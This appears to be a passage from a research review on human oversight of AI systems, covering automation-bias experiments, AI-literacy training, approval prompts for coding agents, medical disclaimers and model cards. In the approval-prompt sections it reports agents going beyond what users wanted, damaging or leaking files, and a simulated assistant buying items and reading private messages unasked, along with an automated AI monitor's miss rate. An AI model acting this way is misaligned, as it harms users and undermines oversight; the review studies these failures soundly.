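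The players' liking for quotations fits the idea that the effort of checking matters, because they could compare a quotation with the question in seconds. But a quotation shows only that the words appear in the question, and the answer may still not follow from them. These results are also correlations, and with so many features, some will look important by chance. A researcher who watched recordings of the matches judged that explanations guided only 4.4% of the decisions to revise an answer, while agreement between AI systems or with the team guided 54.8%.

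### An overseer who cannot check the answer

The EU AI Act expects overseers of high-risk systems to be able to interpret the systems' output, but an explanation can be readable without showing how a system produced that output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between how sensible an explanation seems to people, how closely it reflects the model's actual process and how well it helps people achieve their goal. An explanation can be useful without reflecting the process. For example, a person can confirm that 8,633 is not prime by multiplying 89 by 97, however the model reached its answer. But an overseer who must decide whether a recruitment system is fair needs to know the real process, because the system could reject an applicant for her age and give the explanation, also true, that she has little experience.

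The participants in Palod and colleagues' study who said they could not solve a problem come closest to an overseer who cannot check an answer. They judged 46.7% of the answers correctly with no explanation, 51.2% with a one-sided argument, 56.7% with a two-sided one and 58.9% with a reasoning trace, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. On these figures, such an overseer's approval adds little assurance that an answer is right, whichever explanation comes with it.

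The overseer could still be useful by choosing which answers an expert should review. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the overseer refers every answer they would reject. With the acceptance rates from the full groups in the experiment, the results would be these:

| Shown with the answer | Answers referred | Errors among them | Errors expected in a random selection of that size |
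|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 402 | 46 | 40 |
| Reasoning trace | 271 | 46 | 27 |
| Argument for the answer | 276 | 42 | 28 |
| Arguments for and against | 344 | 53 | 34 |

With a trace, the overseer refers as many errors as with the answer alone, but gives the expert a third less to read. Two-sided arguments expose seven more errors but lead to 73 more referrals. About half the errors still get through in every case. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, but they might reject fewer answers if errors were rare.

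An explanation that the overseer can partly check would probably help more. An overseer who cannot judge a legal argument can still confirm that a cited case exists and contains the quoted passage, which would expose an invented source but not a bad inference. If the overseer cannot check any of the explanation, the system's record on similar cases is a better guide than how convincing the explanation sounds. The quiz teams were not told beforehand how accurate the AI systems were, but they could watch them succeed and fail. When two systems disagreed and one was right, the teams' rate of choosing the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

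## Studies of automation bias in trained people

Most participants in the experiments on warnings and explanations had little training in the task and none in the AI's failings. Overseers in a hospital or a cockpit know their subject, and an employer can teach them how a system goes wrong. Laws that rely on human oversight assume that such knowledge helps. Psychologists tested this assumption on cockpit automation in the 1990s, and others have since run similar tests with physicians and chatbots.

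### Errors of omission and commission

A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that an automated aid failed to report, and a commission error by following an aid's wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. Suppose a pharmacist uses software that flags dangerous drug combinations. Dispensing a dangerous pair because no flag appeared is an omission error. Refusing a harmless pair because of a mistaken flag is a commission error if the correct information was available.

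*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes a flight-simulator experiment with 80 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and said that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

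| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events the aid missed or got wrong (by subtraction) | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six events it missed, while people without it overlooked 0.2 of the same six. People with the aid also followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, even though a correct gauge was on the same screen. They made these errors despite knowing that the aid could fail. Of the 40 people with the aid, 37 recalled that it was fallible, and the other three still estimated that it sometimes failed. On average, they thought it was right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%.

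They still did better overall with the aid than without it. But someone who only followed the aid would have scored 88, so also watching the gauges added less than one correct response in 100.

### Telling people about the bias

In a second experiment, Skitka told 144 students, working alone or in pairs, that the aid could fail. One group were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another that they must. A third group also had to check everything, but were first told that people tend to rely too much on such aids and make these two kinds of error. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

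The third group averaged 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for people told only that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must. Telling people to check had no significant effect by itself, and neither did the word on the screen or the presence of a second person. None of the measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

This is some of the best evidence for the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, since describing the bias to people made them follow fewer wrong instructions and a plain order to check did not. But that awareness may achieve little, because the best-informed group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Omission errors may be harder to reduce because nothing prompts people to check when the aid misses an event, as a wrong instruction can. They can catch the event only by watching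 the gauges all the time.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. One kind of instruction did cut commission errors by a third, so this last claim is fair only if "prevent" means "eliminate". The review reaches a similar conclusion about complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Experts show it too, practice alone does not cure it, and it arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. An employer creates that situation by adding oversight of an AI system to someone's existing duties.

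### Experienced pilots and the feeling of being accountable

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. The more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, perhaps because they had learned from years of using reliable equipment that they rarely needed to check.

The researchers also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This second finding came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. In an experiment with students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, making people answerable for their accuracy or their overall performance did reduce automation bias. The results may differ because pilots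 already expect to answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's demand adds little, whereas students in a laboratory usually have nothing at stake.

In Skitka's first simulator experiment, people who felt that the automated aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both omission and commission. A company can tell staff that the software may be wrong, yet organise the work so that catching its mistakes no longer seems to be their job.

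Paying people to be accurate seems to protect them only weakly. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment in which people could consult a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Paying them for correct answers raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% accuracy of people who had no AI.

### Meeting failures instead of hearing about them

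Experiencing a system's failures can do more than being warned about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), a study of 24 engineering students who learned to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and suggested repairs. During training, the researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then missed two of the ten training faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

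In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the 10 students who had only heard about failures, 8 (80%) also overlooked that fault, compared with 2 of the 11 (18.2%) who had met failures in training. The groups were small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. When the aid missed another fault three faults later, the groups performed similarly, with 22.2% of the first and 18.2% of the second overlooking it. Experiencing one real failure had apparently helped the first group in a way that the warning had not.

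On the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. About 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. The aid had missed two faults during the test, and half the students had seen it miss two more in training, but these misses did not make them check its diagnoses. They seem to have learned that its alarm was unreliable while still trusting its diagnoses.

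An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures could occur, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this, because people who can tell the reliable parts of a system from the unreliable ones trust it more appropriately. But it also means that an employer's training has to include failures of every function. That may be feasible for a machine that raises alarms and gives diagnoses, but a general-purpose chatbot can fail in far more ways than a course could demonstrate.

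Students made most of the wrong repairs because they checked too little. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it, so better training in when to check would not have helped them.

### Lessons about chatbots

Schools and employers now teach "AI literacy", which usually includes how language models work and where they fail. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a lesson that took about four minutes to read. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either the lesson or a short general introduction to ChatGPT. The students then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight mathematics puzzles, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one. The last row of the table is calculated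 from the acceptance rates.

| | General introduction | Lesson on workings, limits and use |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The lesson made students reject significantly more right solutions. They also accepted fewer wrong ones, but this change was smaller and not significant. The study had too few students to support the unqualified claim in its title. From the paper's figures, the 95% interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the lesson could have prevented nearly half of the over-reliance.

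Students who rejected a wrong solution still chose another wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Students who rejected a right solution could not return to it after working through the puzzle, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. Outside the experiment, some of these overly cautious students would have returned to the right answer and lost only time.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. In one, by Chiang and Yin, the text warned people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, so they could tell when to be careful. General calls for distrust have done worse. According to TRR 318, a German research centre, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found that urging people to be sceptical of an AI's image classifications did not improve their performance and tended to harm it.

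Longer teaching with practice looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school took a two-hour workshop. They discussed faulty chatbot answers, predicted whether a given prompt would work, tried it and revised it. Two days later they used a chatbot to solve science problems. The worksheet for each problem suggested a prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

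Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the deficient prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not. The two groups accepted good prompts at similar rates. After a deficient prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems.

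The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the classes may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues also excluded another 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Even so, the pupils changed their behaviour, which is more than most warnings have achieved. They had practised recognising bad prompts, which teenagers can fix. Spotting a fluent false statement about photosynthesis is harder, and the workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources.

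Some failures persist after this kind of teaching because users help cause them. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied conversations in which users' mistaken rankings influenced the chatbot's advice. Training in AI literacy and prompting reduced direct copying of the users' rankings, but their errors still affected the advice.

### Physicians with training in AI

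*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. This was far more instruction than a four-minute text or the one-line notice that made no clear difference to medical students. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources. One group got the recommendations unaltered, while the other got recommendations with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

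| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points in reasoning score and 37 points in correct diagnoses. Using the AI was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group used it.

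The course did not make these physicians immune to faulty advice. The trial could not test whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also did not measure how much the faulty advice misled them, because the second group received errors in place of good advice. Their lower scores combine the harm from the errors with the loss of the help that the first group received. Separating the two would require a third group with no AI.

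### Specialists

In most studies, knowledge of the subject offers some protection. The clearest figures come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

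| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but were still right less than half the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that training level protected residents even more, but its sample is too small for the result to be reliable. The advantage was smaller in education. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on teaching decisions. When a wrong suggestion carried only an AI label, tutors gave wrong answers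 66% of the time, against 75.5% for the public. When it came with the AI's reasoning, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

Telling experts that an AI system is unreliable does not eliminate automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

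One possible remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this order with 46 dermatology physicians, nearly half with at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported each one, and could revise their own. The errors in the AI's answers were the system's own, not planted for the study.

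Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time, and when they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own 64.6% of the time. Their responses depended heavily on the citations:

| Physician's view of the cited sources | Switched to the AI's right answer | Gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
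|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues call the top right-hand figure a key safety risk. But trusting the citations was mostly sensible, since the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% of the others. It is also unclear how much the citations contributed to the switches. A physician who had already accepted the AI's answer might have judged its sources more generously.

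The paper's counts also imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have done better than their actual 82.6% if they had adopted all its answers. They lost more correct answers by resisting the AI than by deferring to it. However, these were multiple-choice questions from existing collections, and a model may do less well on patients.

Every physician answered alone first, so the study cannot show whether that step helped. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), came closer to testing this by using AI as both a first and a second opinion. Physicians made better diagnoses with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but they were not clearly better than the AI alone. The summary does not report an advantage for either order, so it remains unclear whether physicians should be required to make their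 own judgement first.

### How often real systems fail

Like the tests of hedges and confidence labels, most of these experiments used error rates that few customers would tolerate in a product, which exaggerates the total harm from relying on the aid. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid added 0.127 correct responses for each event it handled correctly and cost 0.516 for each event it missed or got wrong. If f is the share of events on which it fails, and these figures stay the same, people are better off with it as long as

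(1 − f) × 0.127 > f × 0.516,

which holds while f is below about 20%. With a failure rate of 1%, the aid would add about 12 correct responses per 100 events. A researcher who looked only at the one failure would see a person blindly following a machine.

As with explanations, following the aid can be sensible when the likely benefit of checking doesn't justify the effort. Participants in the simulator could check the correct gauge with a glance, so their commission errors are hard to defend. But the joystick task demanded constant attention, and even a glance took attention away from it, which a count of commission errors doesn't measure.

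Frequent errors can also make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. One missed fault made Bahner's students wary, and a physician who sees three bad recommendations in six cases could easily become suspicious. If a hospital's system made one serious error in 500 cases, a physician might use it for months before seeing one. Fewer patients would suffer from the system's errors, but the physician might be less likely to catch each error than the physicians in the trial were.

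An employer could address part of this by planting known errors in routine work and revealing them immediately afterwards, before they affected anyone. Overseers would keep encountering failures after their training, and the employer would learn how many they catch. If Bahner and colleagues are right that people learn only about the kind of failure they experience, the planted errors would have to resemble the ones the system makes, including failures to report problems.

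## Records from deployed systems: approval prompts, disclaimers and model cards

Unlike most of the experiments, records from products in use show how people behave at real failure rates. But a log usually shows that someone clicked "approve", not whether approving was a mistake.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Before running a command that could have side effects, many agents ask the user to allow or refuse it. The prompt gives the user the job of overseeing the agent and accurately shows the command it is about to run.

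Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, accept 97% of its approval prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that many people approve single commands by reflex.

The 97% approval rate is not enough to show this. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, but few care how an agent lists the files in a folder. Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allows some commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

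Anthropic also ran a study in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task, and partway through each session the text of one approval prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check, in which another AI model judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

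Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. This looks like the habituation to repeated warnings that security researchers have recorded. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, which could explain some of the drop.

The company published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with the automated check by default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so a bad command would have done them little harm, and 13.6% may be too low for developers protecting their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

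The check looks slightly worse on real cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account from Anthropic, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

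### What the prompts leave out

The command in Anthropic's study was obviously dangerous from its text, but many dangerous commands are harder to recognise. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 31 reports, an approval prompt gave the user too little information. One prompt was for permission to run "python3 setup.py", a routine way to install software, but approving it meant approving whatever the script contained. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. People rarely report a prompt that worked, so these numbers don't show how often prompts fail.

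Developers say they want to know whether an action fits the task and whether they can undo it, but the command seldom shows either. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About two-thirds of those asked were less likely to approve a request that didn't match the task. Interviewees distinguished between deleting a file they could restore and making a change they couldn't reverse, although both requests may look equally routine.

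Reading the prompts is also more worthwhile when the actions can't be undone. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous and each prompt takes ten seconds to read, a developer would spend about 83 minutes reading for every dangerous command. That is too long if a backup would repair the damage in five minutes, but very little if the command would erase a company's customer records. When prompts don't show which kind of damage is possible, developers can't use them to decide which commands to check carefully.

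In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the share who read carefully is probably lower than 47.7%.

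Developers who are careful with code are not always careful with approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other users was 67%, and the difference was not significant. A command can expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code later won't catch it.

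The same survey asked whether people knew of any security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. Of those who did, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless; developers who approve freely may instead run into more trouble, and so know of more incidents. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that hearing about incidents makes developers much more careful.

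### Prompts that state the consequence

An approval prompt can describe the next step accurately and completely but still omit what the user needs to know to judge it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a report from the raw invoices, then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't tell that the request breaks the instruction without knowing how the agent made the file.

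*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to test four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind of prompt and made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The simplest prompt briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the command, and the third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but also stated the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The table's d′ values are calculated from the two approval rates.

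| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23 seconds |
| With instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 39 seconds |
| With consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33 seconds |

Better content seems to have helped people tell unsafe requests from safe ones, although it also made them somewhat more reluctant to approve requests, which was the main effect of the general warnings. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, from the log to the stated consequence, lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points (95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8), so stating the consequence may have added nothing beyond the log except faster decisions. When a violation depended on a chain of several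 steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so any design that made people refuse more looked better than it would where unsafe requests are rare. If only ten requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people approved each kind of request at the same rates, stating the consequence would stop about three more unsafe requests than the short description. It would also lead to 58 more refusals of harmless requests and take almost five extra hours. That could be worthwhile for payments or deletions, where one mistake can do serious damage, but not for every command an agent runs. People would probably also read less closely if nearly every request were harmless.

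Describing consequences in plain language is not enough by itself to protect people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day lasting about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Every prompt described the action in ordinary words, including any amount or recipient. Participants who decided on each action separately still approved these seven actions about 40% of the time.

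Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, publishing, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps people take a prompt that follows from their own rule as proof that the system is under control, though Yan did not test this. Assignment was also not fully random, because later recruits all joined the group with rules.

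Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that decided case by case, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might well welcome. But the results suggest that people need more than a clear description of an action. Hossain and colleagues' two best prompts repeated the user's original instruction next to the request so people could compare them, though no one has tested that feature separately.

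### Medical disclaimers

Unlike an approval prompt, a disclaimer in a chatbot's answer doesn't require a decision from the user, and developers can drop it without users noticing. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions from real internet searches to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", which both disclose what the model is and warn that it may be wrong. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

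The disclaimers from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did not match the level of danger. They appeared in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. The researchers sent the questions through the developers' programming interfaces, so the audit missed any standing notice in the chatbot apps that most patients use.

The audit reported a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the 1.05% is inconsistent with the audit's other results. Google's 2025 model added a disclaimer to 26.9% of answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin photographs. The three other 2025 models were close to zero, so the average across all four is about 10%.

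Models still advise people to see a doctor, which didn't count as a disclaimer in this audit. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 908 answers from four models in July 2025. In 97% of them, the model told the patient to consult a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. The models gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases. An AI model rated the answers, and its agreement with doctors on a sample ranged from moderate to substantial.

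Other counts are much higher than Sharma and colleagues'. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues' audit found rates of 1 or 2% for OpenAI's chest X-ray and skin answers by late 2024. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found that newer chatbots included disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about back pain but only 28% of answers about images. The wording of the question and the definition of a disclaimer greatly affect these rates. The audit is good evidence that one kind of sentence became rare in answers to plain questions, but not that chatbots stopped urging caution.

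None of these studies observed patients, so they cannot show whether losing the disclaimers left anyone worse off. The experiments on general notices suggest that the disclaimers did little. A warning such as "See a doctor today if the pain spreads" is closer to what warning researchers recommend, because it tells people what to do. Disclaimers would be more useful if they appeared mainly on bad answers, but *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

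Companies may have had a reason to drop disclaimers even if the disclaimers protected nobody. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that removing them makes people worry less about false advice and so use the product more. This is an outside expert's interpretation, and no company has admitted to it.

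### How often users question an answer

In Biswas and Lin's chat logs, users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers that made a checkable claim. The rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such answers, users questioned or disputed at least 71% of these answers.

Across all conversations, a user who has just challenged or queried an answer is about 25 percentage points more likely to do so again. This link almost vanishes within a single conversation, so one doubt does not seem to prompt the next. The pattern comes mostly from some conversations being sceptical throughout. The average of 28.7% therefore does not mean that a typical user checks about one answer in four.

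Users' scepticism depends more on the subject of the conversation than on the wording of the answer. Of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14.0% were highly sceptical, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. A likely reason is that faulty code is easier to notice than weak writing, because the code stops working. Biswas and Lin also tried to predict the user's reaction, scoring their predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the opening topic, the kind of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592. Those based on features of the answer, including disclaimers and expressions of uncertainty, scored 0.551. Both scores are poor, but the second makes it unlikely that a disclaimer has a large effect on what users say next.

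Answers with disclaimers drew more questions and objections, though chatbots probably add disclaimers on subjects that people argue about anyway. The people in these records had also chosen to publish their conversations or donate them to researchers. But the rate of questioning was similar in the two collections, at 30.3% and 25.2%, which makes it less likely that one unusual group produced the result. It is impossible to say whether 28.7% is too low without knowing how many answers were wrong.

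### Model cards and their readers

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each card to state who made the model, what data the developers used, and the model's intended uses, test results and limits. Their main innovation was to ask for separate test results for different groups, for example by age, sex or skin type, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. They expected readers to include software developers, policymakers and people affected by the model.

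Few published cards meet this standard. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Fewer than half the models had a card in October 2022, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections gave results such as accuracy scores. That is about one card in 25, so a clinic that wanted to know how a model performs on darker skin would usually find no answer in its card.

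The most downloaded models had better cards, with a limitations section in 39 of the top 100. Model cards may have improved since then. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90%, but only about 20% explained how to interpret the model's decisions. The two surveys used different samples and methods, so the size of any improvement is uncertain.

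Liang and colleagues also tested whether better model cards increase downloads. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers measured how much downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and compared this with the change for 92 similar models that got no new card. They report a moderate increase relative to the comparison group.

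Download counts are a poor measure of whether model cards protect people. A reader who learns from a card that a model is unsuitable should not download it, so an effective card could lower the count. Downloads could also rise because the card explained how to run the model or made it look professional. The experiment suggests that documentation attracts users, but not that it improves their choices.

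Hardly anything else is known about whether people decide differently after reading a card. Even specialists may not read them.

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) tested a version of model cards that is easier to explore. All the experts interviewed for it had seen some form of documentation for AI models, but only six already knew of model cards.

Defenders of model cards can reply that the readers who matter are professionals rather than ordinary users. An evaluator can repeat a published test, a journalist can report that a developer left a test out, a hospital can refuse to buy a product without that test, and a regulator can compare the card with what the product does. Each of them could protect thousands of people who never open the card, much as food labels helped shoppers who didn't read them by leading manufacturers to change recipes.

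Some evidence supports the first part of this argument, that outside scrutiny changes what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores large AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because companies gave the researchers information they had not previously made public. It fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. That edition had new questions and new companies, so its average is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the earlier gain was not secure.

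The evidence for the second part, that publication leads to safer products or better purchases, is much weaker. The index measures what companies disclose, so a company could score well while selling a harmful model. Intermediaries are also limited by what the card contains. A journalist can notice a missing limitations section, but a hospital needs results for its own kind of patient. A developer who writes the card voluntarily can choose which tests to include, and may leave those results out. Many people who download a free model have no purchasing department or regulator between them and the developer.

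Researchers could test the argument by giving procurement teams the same set of models with and without full cards, and recording whether they buy the one that is unsuitable for the stated purpose. Until someone does, the best example of a record leading to a product change is Anthropic's replacement of its approval prompts. The company measured how its users behaved and replaced the prompts for most of them, without first having to get anyone to read more carefully. It also had a commercial reason, since an agent that stops less often gets more work done.

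## Interviews and case reports of people who knew

Product logs show what people did but rarely what they knew. In interviews and case reports, people can explain what they understood about an AI system and why they kept using it. The best-known report of this kind dates from the 1960s.

### The secretary who asked to be alone with ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum developed the program ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1967. In its most famous form, it imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what a person typed and turning their words into questions. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was. After exchanging a few lines with it, she asked him to leave the room.

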